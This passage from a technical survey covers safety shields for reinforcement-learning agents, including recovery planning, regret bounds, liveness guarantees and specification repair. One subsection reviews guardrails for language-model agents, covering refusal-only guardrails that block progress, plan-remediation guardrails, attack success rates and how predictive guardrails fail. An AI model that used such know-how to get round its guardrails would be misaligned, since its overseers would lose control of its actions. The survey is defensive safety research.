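Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They added a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it relaxes the constraints. It steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

### Recovery under learned dynamics

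In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli extend Bastani's approach to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. They model the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives an error margin with each prediction. The margin widens where past observations are scarce.

A state is $\epsilon$-recoverable if, after the agent's proposed action, the backup policy would return the agent to the lasting safe set within $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For each step of the recovery, the shield calculates a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. It allows the action only if all these regions lie within the permitted states and the final region lies within the lasting safe set.

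As in *RECREG*, the risks allowed at each step add up to a bound on the risk of the whole run. The proof follows Bastani's induction. With a limit of 0.01% per step, the bound is about 2% for a run of 200 steps and 10% for one of 1,000.

The guarantee requires that the agent start in the lasting safe set and that the backup policy keep it there despite any disturbance. The system must also respond smoothly to small changes, the model's error margins must be correct, and the predicted states must roughly follow a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli checked the last assumption with statistical tests. In the tasks with obstacles, the predicted states failed these tests at more than half of the steps checked. With 5,000 samples, such tests can detect deviations too small to matter, and the researchers judged that the assumption broadly held. They also say their approximate sampling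 method may have caused some of the failures.

They compared their method with two other shields, model predictive shielding (MPS) and its dynamic version (DMPS). They also compared it with two unshielded methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which train the agent to keep violations low on average. Both MPS shields were given an exact model and faced no disturbances. The table gives average rewards after training for five of the ten tasks, with safety rates in brackets. All three shields had a safety rate of 100%.

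| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| One obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

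The Gaussian process shield did about as well as shields that knew the dynamics exactly. Its lead over DMPS in the obstacle tasks is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since each result averages only five runs. In the cart-pole task, all the shielded methods got much less reward than the unshielded ones.

The safety rates apply to the agents at the end of training. Early in training, the error margins were still unreliable and the shielded agent broke the safety rules. A robot that must not crash even once would therefore need a well-tested model before it starts to learn.

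The recovery horizon varied with the task, up to 100 steps. In the obstacle tasks it was 20 or 40 steps, enough for the agent to stop from top speed. Once the horizon is long enough for the backup policy to bring the agent to safety, extending it adds computation but has little other effect.

That computation is slow. For the cart-pole, choosing an action took 1.7 seconds with a horizon of 20 steps and 6.5 seconds with 100. A physical cart-pole would need corrections far more often. Checking 5,000 random samples of possible futures instead took 36 seconds with the shorter horizon and 116 seconds with the longer one. To certify a risk of 0.01% per step with 99% confidence, the shield would need about 46,000 samples.

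The hopping robot shows that a long horizon cannot make up for a weak backup policy. The one-legged robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli could verify only a tiny lasting safe set around its standing position. Although the shield looked 100 steps ahead, it classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright for 1,000 steps under the shield's control.

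## Is it better to plan a way out of danger than to fall back on a fixed manoeuvre?

The hopping robot earned its points by standing still, and a fixed backup policy can bring an agent to the same standstill even when its braking works perfectly. Suppose a large crate stands between a delivery robot and its goal, and the robot's own policy drives straight at the goal. Shortly before the crate, the proposed action fails Bastani's recoverability test and the shield brakes. Once the robot has slowed down, its next proposal passes the test and it drives forward again. After a few rounds, it is right in front of the crate. Every proposal to drive on now fails the test, and the backup policy can only brake, so the robot stays there.

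The robot stays safe but makes no progress, although the way round the crate may be only a few steps long. More training doesn't necessarily help. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee and colleagues found that a shield with a fixed backup policy often intervened more as training went on. The agent explored less and stuck more closely to the direct route, which the obstacles blocked.

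### What a stop costs

Banerjee and colleagues measure this cost as *recovery regret*: the reward that the agent loses, on average, because the backup policy acts in situations where another action would have been better. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can still collect from state $s$, with later rewards discounted as usual. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected reward if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. Then

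$$RR(\pi_{\text{backup}},\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{I}(s)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\mathbb{I}(s)$ is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup policy in $s$, and 0 otherwise. The distribution $\rho^{\pi}$ weights each state by how often the shielded agent visits it, and later visits count for less.

Suppose that reaching the goal earns the robot 10 points, the way round the crate takes six steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot sets off immediately, the delivery is worth $0.9^5\times 10=5.90$ points. If it stands still for one step first, the delivery is worth $0.9^6\times 10=5.31$, so one stop loses 0.59 points. The loss is this small because $Q^*$ is calculated for a robot that acts optimally after the stop. But the robot in front of the crate stops again at every later step. Its recovery regret is 0.59, the weighted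 average of the losses per step. The discounted losses, $0.59+0.53+0.48+\dots$, add up to 5.90, the whole value of the delivery.

### Searching for a rewarding recovery

Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) keeps Bastani's test and changes what happens when an action fails it. Instead of braking, a planner searches for the sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_n$ that solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\ &\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & s_{i+1}=T(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,n-1,\\ & s_i \text{ recoverable}\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,n.\end{aligned}$$

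Here $T$ gives the next state and $R$ the reward. The sum covers rewards within the planning horizon of $n$ steps, and the last term covers later rewards using the agent's learned estimate $Q$ of long-term reward. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle that the agent can pass equally well on either side, except that a puddle further along on the right would reduce its reward. The puddle lies beyond the horizon, so the sum is the same for both routes, but the learned estimate is lower on the right and the planner goes left.

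The agent carries out only the first action of the plan. At the next step, its own policy proposes another action, and the planner runs again only if that action fails the test. If the planner finds no plan, the agent follows the backup policy. In each case, the next state is recoverable, so Bastani's safety proof still holds.

The predictive safety filter chooses the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. If the agent proposes driving a robot into a crate, that action may well be to stop. DMPS instead searches for the most rewarding plan, even if it starts in quite a different direction.

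The planner still depends on the fixed backup policy, both as a last resort and for checking plans. It accepts a plan only if the backup policy could bring the agent to safety from every state along the way. If the backup policy is to brake, for example, the planner rejects a route with a bend that the agent must take too fast to brake safely, even if the agent could steer safely round the bend and has no other route past an obstacle. A better backup policy therefore gives the planner more routes to choose from.

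Actions such as acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the planner tries a random sample. It draws ten actions, discards those that lead to unrecoverable states, and repeats this from the most promising of the remaining states. In the experiments it did this 100 times per plan, so it examined about 1,000 states, compared with more than 100,000 in a full tree with ten actions per state and a depth of five.

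Whenever the shield intervenes during training, the learning algorithm stores both the rejected action, with a large penalty, and the action the agent carried out, with the reward it received. The agent can then learn the planner's detours and estimate long-term reward more accurately, and those estimates improve the planner's later choices.

### What the regret bound assumes

Banerjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited search, the recovery regret of DMPS is at most of order $\gamma^n$, so it shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. The proof first bounds the loss in a single state. Let $B$ be the largest error of the learned estimate $Q$ in any state that the agent can reach in $n$ steps, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the loss that results from examining only $m$ samples. If $a$ is the first action of the plan, then

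$$0\le V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le 2B\gamma^n+\epsilon_m.$$

The error $B$ counts twice because the planner may overestimate the value of the plan it chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. Both errors concern rewards at least $n$ steps away, so discounting multiplies them by $\gamma^n$. As the number of samples grows, $\epsilon_m$ goes to zero.

The proof assumes that the planner eventually finds a plan if one exists, and that its plans approach the best one as it searches longer. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the states and actions form a closed and bounded set, and that $Q$ varies continuously. These conditions keep $B$ finite. A variant of the theorem replaces the assumption that the set of states is bounded with limits on how fast the values change and how far the agent can move in one step, and gives a slightly weaker bound of order $n\gamma^n$.

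The proof also implicitly assumes that the best possible route runs entirely through recoverable states. It compares the plan with that route, and the planner can't match it otherwise. On a course with a fast bend, the best route may leave those states, so some regret could remain however far ahead the planner searched.

The bound also falls slowly when the discount factor is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^n$ is still 0.95 at a horizon of five steps and takes 69 steps to fall to one half. At short horizons, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on $B$, which is large early in training.

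### Moving obstacles and rotating gates

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS with a five-step horizon on 13 benchmarks. Five had a static environment, such as a road with a speed limit or a plane with one fixed obstacle. The other eight combined four tasks with two kinds of agent, one that could accelerate in any direction (double-integrator dynamics) and one with two separately driven wheels. In one task, obstacles moved in small circles on the way to the goal. In the other three, the goal lay behind a rotating circular wall with a small opening, behind two such walls, or behind two thicker ones that left less time to get through.

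The DMPS paper compares DMPS with Bastani's fixed-backup shield (MPS) and four other methods. REVEL, which learns policies that a program can verify, needs a worst-case model of the environment, so it was tested only on the static tasks. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3 have no shield. The table shows the results for the moving environments, averaged over five training runs. "Unshielded" is the best return among the three unshielded methods.

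| Task | Agent | Interventions per episode, MPS | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 | −4.2 |
| One gate | Any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | −2.0 |
| Two gates | Any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 | −3.6 |
| Two thick gates | Any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −2.8 |
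| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | −3.6 |
| One gate | Two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | −2.4 |
| Two gates | Two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 | −1.9 |
| Two thick gates | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 | −2.5 |

Over these eight rows, DMPS intervened 76% less often than MPS. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, and in the first agent's hardest task the fixed-backup shield overrode the agent for almost half that many steps. The benefit of planning varied a lot. With a single gate, the fixed manoeuvre did almost as well. For the two-wheeled agent among moving obstacles, planning reduced interventions by only 27%, a difference no larger than the spread between training runs.

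The unshielded agents never achieved a positive return in these tasks. Because collisions carried heavy penalties, they learned to avoid both the walls and the goal, and they lost points for every step they spent outside. In a static task with an obstacle directly in the way, however, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned higher returns (33.0 and 34.1) than DMPS (20.2) and MPS (−1.8), but they broke the safety rules 0.9 and 6.4 times per episode. Planning in DMPS recovered much, but not all, of the reward lost with the fixed manoeuvre in MPS.

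The gap between 13.0 and −0.9 comes from how the agents handled the two thick gates. When an MPS agent tried to cross the first opening, the backup policy pushed it back outside. The agent therefore rarely saw what lay behind the gate and couldn't learn how to continue. By the end of training, most MPS runs still couldn't get past the first gate. DMPS agents got through early in training because a plan that passed the gate scored higher than one that retreated.

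Early DMPS runs also had problems. One agent passed both gates but then failed to head reliably for the centre. Another spent much of its run trying to cross the second gate, retreated, and stayed stuck for a while before it got through. Both agents still had poor estimates of long-term reward (a large $B$), so the planner aimed at the wrong states. With more training, the estimates improved and the agents crossed the gates more directly.

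### What planning requires

DMPS needs an exact model in which every action has a single, known outcome. The obstacles in the experiments moved along paths that the planner could predict perfectly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* covers random disturbances, and the Gaussian process shield covers learned dynamics, but both plan recoveries only for safety, without considering reward. Banerjee and colleagues expect that DMPS could also work with random outcomes, but leave this to future work. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that all shields of this family need a description of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them.

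Planning each step took 0.4 seconds on average. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, and it could need that distance for the manoeuvre. The program was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so faster code would help. But the computation grew roughly exponentially with the horizon, as it did in *Snake*.

A short planning horizon may be enough. In the task with two thick gates, agents with five-step and nine-step horizons eventually performed equally well, though the nine-step agent reached that level sooner. An agent with a one-step horizon did far worse on both reward and interventions. One would not expect this gap from the theoretical bound, because with a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^n$ is almost the same for one step as for five. A one-step plan relies almost entirely on the learned estimate, and the agent has little chance to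 improve that estimate if it never gets through the gate.

Another way to improve on a hand-designed manoeuvre is to train the backup policy, as Goodall and Belardinelli do in *RECREG*. A trained policy can learn to steer as well as brake, and it needs no search at run time. But it learns only to stay safe, so its training doesn't favour passing the obstacle on the side where the goal is.

### Replanning when the map has changed

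In a grid world, a shield can plan by revising a table of values instead of searching a tree. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has finished training and then meets obstacles that were not there before. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and updates it after both real moves and moves simulated with a model. At each step, their shield does the following:

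1. It checks whether the agent's current policy stays safe over the prediction horizon $N$. If so, the agent follows that policy.
2. Otherwise, it copies the part of the table that covers the states within reach and updates the copy with simulated moves. Whenever a simulated move is unsafe, the program replaces it with the safe action that the shield would impose, so the copy reflects the effect of the shield's own interventions.
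3. The agent takes the action that looks best in the updated copy, after a final safety check. Occasionally it takes a random action instead.

The shield keeps the original table unchanged because an obstacle may disappear, which would make the old values correct again. The random actions help the agent get out of loops. DMPS replans only when the next action would leave the safe region, but this shield also replans when it predicts trouble several steps ahead.

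In the first test, a new wall blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into it. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of the wall for ever. With $N=0$, the agent was still moving back and forth after 30 steps. With $N=1$, it found a way round and reached the goal.

In the second test, a gate on the best route stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the agent's path length relative to the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells, and the computing time per step.

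| Method | New wall: relative path length | New wall: seconds per step | Gate: relative path length | Gate: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop shield | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |
| Agent retrained in the new environment | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |

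Stopping worked best at the gate. The agent with the simple shield waited until the gate opened and then drove through, while the planning agents had already set off on a detour and had to turn back. Jin and colleagues note that the detour would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, and the simple shield would still have waited. A fixed manoeuvre can therefore beat a planner when the obstacle soon goes away by itself, but the shield cannot predict whether it will.

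These grids had at most 49 cells, and each step still took about a second. The planner finds the best safe route only if its model is complete, its horizon covers every state the agent can reach, and the obstacles stay where they are. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any of four directions, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of even the largest grid. A shield that ruled out all of those cells would leave little room to plan a route. Neither this method nor DMPS settles when a shield can guarantee that the agent reaches its destination at all.

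### Recovery instead of refusal in language-model agents

Some AI agents use a language model to choose actions such as purchases or steering commands. Their guardrails usually respond to danger by refusing to act, which is a fixed manoeuvre much like braking. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small language model both to predict whether an action would lead to a later failure and to supply a safer one. In a driving simulation, their guardrail brought more agents safely to the goal than a guardrail that could only stop, and the stop-only guardrail did no better than having none. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail hardly helped, because that guardrail checked only one action ahead and often detected danger too late for recovery. When one such policy steered throughout, it reached the goal in 81.9% of runs.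 The new guardrail has no proof of safety, and it failed in 18.8% of runs when it steered throughout.

Other guardrails return the action to the agent for correction. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "update", to the usual "proceed" and "refuse". With this verdict, the guardrail tells the agent to drop the harmful part of a plan and continue with the rest. On average across the paper's tests, the guardrail cut the attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 28.45% to 68.60%. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested correction by the agent and by a program on customer-service tasks. When the guardrail told the agent which rule a blocked action had broken, the agent later carried out 9.1% of the blocked actions after meeting the missing requirement,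 compared with 5.5% without an explanation. In a separate test on recorded runs, a program searched for a small correction and proved that the rules allowed it. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 actions blocked because of a wrong detail, such as a refund to the wrong account, and typically took 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show how much the corrections would have helped.

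Looking ahead is less reliable when a language model has to predict the consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that blocked an action until the agent had revised it to satisfy the prediction. In office tasks, all four agents broke fewer safety boundaries, but three completed less of their work, and the models processed about six times as much text. In household tasks, three of the four agents finished fewer tasks safely than they did without predictions. The predictions became less reliable over longer horizons. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text for one agent in the office tasks raised its safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered its task completion by 10.5, which suggests that much of the protection came from interrupting the agent and not from the forecast.

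## Can a shield make sure that the agent still reaches its goal?

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to the end of a corridor of four safe cells, A, B, C and D. If it drives back and forth between A and B for ever, it never delivers the parcel but breaks no safety rule, so even a perfect safety shield never intervenes. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but the agent can keep choosing actions that don't lead to its goal. Planned recovery, as in DMPS, makes stalling less common but doesn't rule it out. Lamport gives a parallel from computing in *Session 9 Liveness*. An algorithm trivially obeys the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section at once if no process ever enters one.

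A shield can also stop an agent from reaching a goal that it would otherwise have reached. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that change a controller's command as little as safety permits. The unfiltered controller brings the system to its target from every starting point, but with the filter the system may circle for ever or come to rest somewhere else. These other resting points lie on the edge of the safe region, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the controller's push towards the obstacle. If the system has two state variables and the unsafe region is bounded, there is always at least one such point. It may be harmless, because the system ends up there only if it starts on one particular curve. But some resting points attract the system from everywhere nearby, and for one obstacle shape a point of this kind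 exists whichever stabilising controller the designers choose.

### Why blocking bad actions is not enough

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. If a run violates a *safety* property, some finite part of it is already beyond repair, whatever happens next. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run is ever beyond repair. If $\alpha$ stands for a finite run and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation, $P$ is a liveness property if

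$$\forall\alpha\ \exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\models P,$$

which means that every beginning has some continuation that satisfies $P$. After a million trips between A and B, the robot can still drive on to C and D. There is no step at which it breaks the requirement to arrive, and so no single action that a shield could block to prevent the violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a violation can enforce only safety properties if they know nothing except the steps so far. Schneider adds that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one, instead of stopping the program, makes no material difference.

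A shield can get round this limit by enforcing a stricter safety rule that guarantees the agent reaches its goal. The simplest such rule is a deadline. It replaces a liveness property, such as "nobody waits for ever", with a safety property, such as "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum", whose violation can be detected as soon as the time runs out. If the robot at A has 13 steps left and needs three to reach D, it can go to B and back five times before the shield allows only moves east. The shield has to include the remaining time in the state, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the deadline. The designers also have to find a deadline that the robot can always meet.

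### Keeping the goal within reach

Delivering a parcel without a collision is a *reach-avoid* requirement, which means that the agent must reach a goal state with probability 1 and have probability 0 of entering an unsafe state. The requirement combines a liveness property (reaching the goal) with a safety property (avoiding unsafe states). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs combines a liveness property with a safety property.

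Now add a ramp from B down to a basement that is safe but has no way back up. A safety shield lets the robot take the ramp. A reach-avoid shield has to block it, and a program can work this out in advance:

1. It starts with the winning region for safety and removes every state from which no sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal.
2. It blocks every action that might lead to a removed state.
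3. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, because each blocked action may cut off further states from the goal.

The first pass removes the basement, and the shield blocks the ramp. From every remaining state, some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. But the shield still allows the robot to shuttle between A and B, because D is never more than three moves away. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses such shields for agents that cannot see their full state. It notes that a shield cannot itself force the agent to visit the goal, but that the agent will reach it under mild assumptions.

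One sufficient assumption is that the agent gives every allowed action some fixed minimum probability. The agent then reaches the goal eventually, but this can take a very long time. Suppose a robot starts at the closed end of a corridor, 20 moves from the goal. If it chooses its direction by coin toss, it needs 400 steps on average. If it moves away from the goal two times out of three, it needs about 4.2 million. The assumption may also fail for a fully trained agent, which may not act at random at all.

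### STARs: adjustable pressure towards the goal

*Follow the STARs* presents a shield that does push the agent. The name stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. The templates come from Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. Instead of a single winning strategy, their program computes a short list of local rules, and every strategy that obeys the rules wins. There are three kinds:

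- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- The agent may take a *co-live* action for a while but must eventually give it up. Such a rule would suit a robot that may cross a building site now but must stay out of it in the long run.
- A *live group* is a set of actions that lead towards the goal. If the agent keeps returning to the states where these actions start, it must also keep taking some action from the group.

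Suppose the corridor robot has to keep delivering parcels to D. The ramp is unsafe, going east from B is one live group, and going east from C is another. If the robot stays at the western end, it must keep returning to B, because A's only exit leads there. If it keeps returning to B, it must keep going east to C, and if it keeps returning to C, it must keep going on to D. If two doors lead from B to C, both belong to the same live group. When one door jams, the robot can obey the rule by using the other, and the program doesn't have to solve the game again.

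In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing one ordinary strategy. The method can miss solutions in principle, but Anand and colleagues report that it found the full winning region in all 1,400 of their benchmark games.

At run time, the STARs shield changes the probabilities with which the agent's policy picks its actions. Let $\mu(a)$ be the policy's probability for action $a$ in the current state. The shield first computes

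$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The counter $n_a$ records how often the agent has taken the co-live action. The counter $n_H$ records how often the agent has been in a state where $H$ offers an action since it last took such an action. The shield rescales the results to add up to 1, sets every probability at or below a threshold $\theta$ to zero, and rescales again. The *enforcement parameter* $\gamma$ controls how fast the pressure builds.

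If a policy goes west from B with probability 90% and east with 10%, and $\gamma=0.1$ and $\theta=0.05$, then one visit to B without going east raises the probability of going east to 18%, and ten such visits raise it to 55%. After 170, the probability of going west has fallen to the threshold, so the robot is certain to go east. It rarely takes that long, because the shielded robot goes east within six visits with probability 85%, compared with 47% for the unshielded one. With $\gamma=1$, a single visit without going east raises the probability to 55%, and the robot is certain to go east after 17.

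The threshold therefore replaces "eventually" with a limit on the number of missed chances, which is a stricter safety rule of the kind Schneider's result allows.

### What is fixed in advance and what the method guarantees

The template is the static part of STARs. Computing it requires knowing which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities, the rewards or the agent's policy. The online part keeps the counters and changes the agent's action probabilities. An operator can also change $\gamma$ during a run, for example raising it when the battery is low and the robot must reach its charger. If a new goal arrives, the program computes a template for it and combines it with the existing one, though it may have to recompute if their rules conflict.

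*Follow the STARs* proves that a shielded agent that starts in the winning region meets the full requirement for any positive $\gamma$ and $\theta$. This holds for every run if the program treated chance as an opponent when it computed the template, and with probability 1 if it treated it as random. The policy must give every action some probability, because the shield would have nothing left to rescale if the policy always chose an unsafe action. Designers can ensure this by adding a tiny amount of randomness to the policy.

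The paper also proves that, for goals the agent must visit again and again, a small enough $\gamma$ keeps the average reward as close to the original as the designers like. This requires that the agent can get from any state in the model to any other. But a small $\gamma$ may also make the agent arrive very late. If $\gamma$ were 0.01, the robot at B would need up to 1,700 missed chances instead of 170.

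The main experiment used 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide. A robot had learned to maximise reward without regard to a separate target area, and the shield had to make it visit that area. The researchers counted visits and measured average reward over 100,000 steps, and compared STARs with a simple method that only made the policy more random. At similar levels of reward, the STARs robot visited the target much more often. The randomised robot wandered and found the target by accident, and no setting raised its visits above a very low level.

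Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits and lowered the reward, most steeply on grids where the target was far from the rewards. The experiment measured how often the robot returned to the target, not how long it took to get there the first time. It didn't compare STARs with other shields because the researchers couldn't get access to the closest existing tools. In a second test, they used STARs to steer a simulated lunar lander to the landing pad after it had learned to land safely anywhere. A shield that enforced only safety could have prevented a crash but would have allowed a landing in the wrong place.

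### A contract with the environment

Some goals depend on what the environment does. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a vacuum robot that must clean every room again and again, provided that every door opens again and again. Engineers write such requirements as *GR(1) specifications*, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification works like a contract: if the environment meets the assumptions, the system must meet the guarantees. In the notation used for the water tank, with $F$ for "eventually", $GF$ means "again and again", and the robot's contract is

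$$GF A_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF A_m\ \rightarrow\ GF G_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF G_n,$$

where $A_i$ means that door $i$ is open and $G_j$ that the robot is in room $j$. Both sides can also contain starting conditions and rules for single steps. The restricted form pays off in computing time, which grows polynomially for GR(1) but doubly exponentially for linear temporal logic in general.

If the environment breaks an assumption, the contract no longer binds the system to anything, and a shield computed from it may have no sensible action to allow. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that rewrites the contract when this happens. One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The original specification has two guarantees:

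$$G(\text{highwater}\rightarrow X\,\text{pump}),\qquad G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

The pump must be on after high water, to prevent flooding, and off after methane, to prevent an explosion. The specification assumes that two steps of pumping bring the water below the danger mark, and that high water and methane never occur together. In training, this holds. After deployment, both sometimes occur at once, and the guarantees then require the pump to be on and off in the same step. The repair goes as follows:

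1. A monitor detects the violation and pauses the agent.
2. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Here it removes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether any strategy can still meet the guarantees. None can, and the program produces a counterexample: the environment sends high water and methane together.
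4. The learning program uses the counterexample to weaken a guarantee. The first becomes $G(\text{highwater}\wedge\neg\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$, so the pump has to run only when there is no methane.
5. The second program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

Logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they consider pumping in methane more dangerous than high water. They prove that the current state always lies in the new winning region, so the agent isn't deadlocked after the repair. But the proof relies on weakening the guarantees as far as necessary, which in the extreme case can remove a guarantee entirely. The agent must also be able to wait safely while the programs run, and the repair may be slow for large specifications.

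### How the repaired shield compares with static ones

The reward in the pump task depends on electricity prices, switching costs and time spent at high water, so a learning agent can earn more reward by pumping early when power is cheap. The table shows the results after deployment. Rewards closer to zero are better, and a run counts as compliant only if it never breaks the methane rule or the weakened pumping rule.

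| Controller | Reward | Compliant runs | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, original specification | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed strategy, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| DQN without shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| DQN with static shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN with adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% | – |

The static shield in the table enforced both original guarantees unless they conflicted, in which case it let the agent's action through. The guarantees conflicted in only about 1% of the steps, but in every run the agent pumped at least once when it should not have. The adaptive shield prevented this with almost no loss of reward. The fixed strategy for the repaired specification was just as compliant but earned much less, because it couldn't adapt to prices.

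The second example was the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the shield had to keep the oxygen from running out. Oxygen began to drain twice as fast once the tank fell to 48 of its 64 units. The static shield, which still assumed the old rate, failed in every run, while the adaptive one always succeeded. A static shield that the researchers computed in advance from the repaired specification also succeeded every time. Its average score of 76 was higher than the adaptive shield's 59, but with five training runs each, the difference is within the statistical uncertainty. The advantage of repair is therefore that the designers don't have to foresee the change.

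*Seaquest* also has goals, which require the submarine to keep rescuing divers at four depths. A trip to the deepest level and back takes 46 moves, but after the change a full tank lasts only 40. The repair removed the goals for the two deepest levels and kept the oxygen rule. The remaining goals stay achievable, but Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield does not enforce them, and they measured success in *Seaquest* by oxygen alone. Unlike STARs, this method therefore leaves it to the agent to reach the goals.

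### Does a goal need a more helpful environment?

A common objection to shields that guarantee the agent will reach its goal is that they need stronger assumptions about the environment than safety shields do. The mine pump example supports this objection. When Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always eventually clear, no strategy could guarantee it, because methane might stay forever and the pump could never run. They had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps again and again.

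This assumption is also harder to check. A single reading can refute the claim that a tank fills by at most 2 litres a second, but no finite series of readings can refute the claim that methane will clear again, since that claim is itself a liveness property. The monitor can warn that methane has been present continuously for a long time, but it can't establish a violation, so it doesn't start a repair. Georgescu and colleagues reply that their method at least makes such assumptions explicit. The check in step 3 fails until the designers write them down, whereas a hand-built controller might depend on them without anyone noticing.

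*Follow the STARs* argues that the assumption is often mild in robotics, because most robots can drive back the way they came, so every goal stays reachable from every safe position. The assumption is reasonable for a robot in an office corridor, but it fails for the robot on the one-way ramp, for a drone whose battery is draining, and for the submarine, which can always turn round but may not have enough oxygen to surface.

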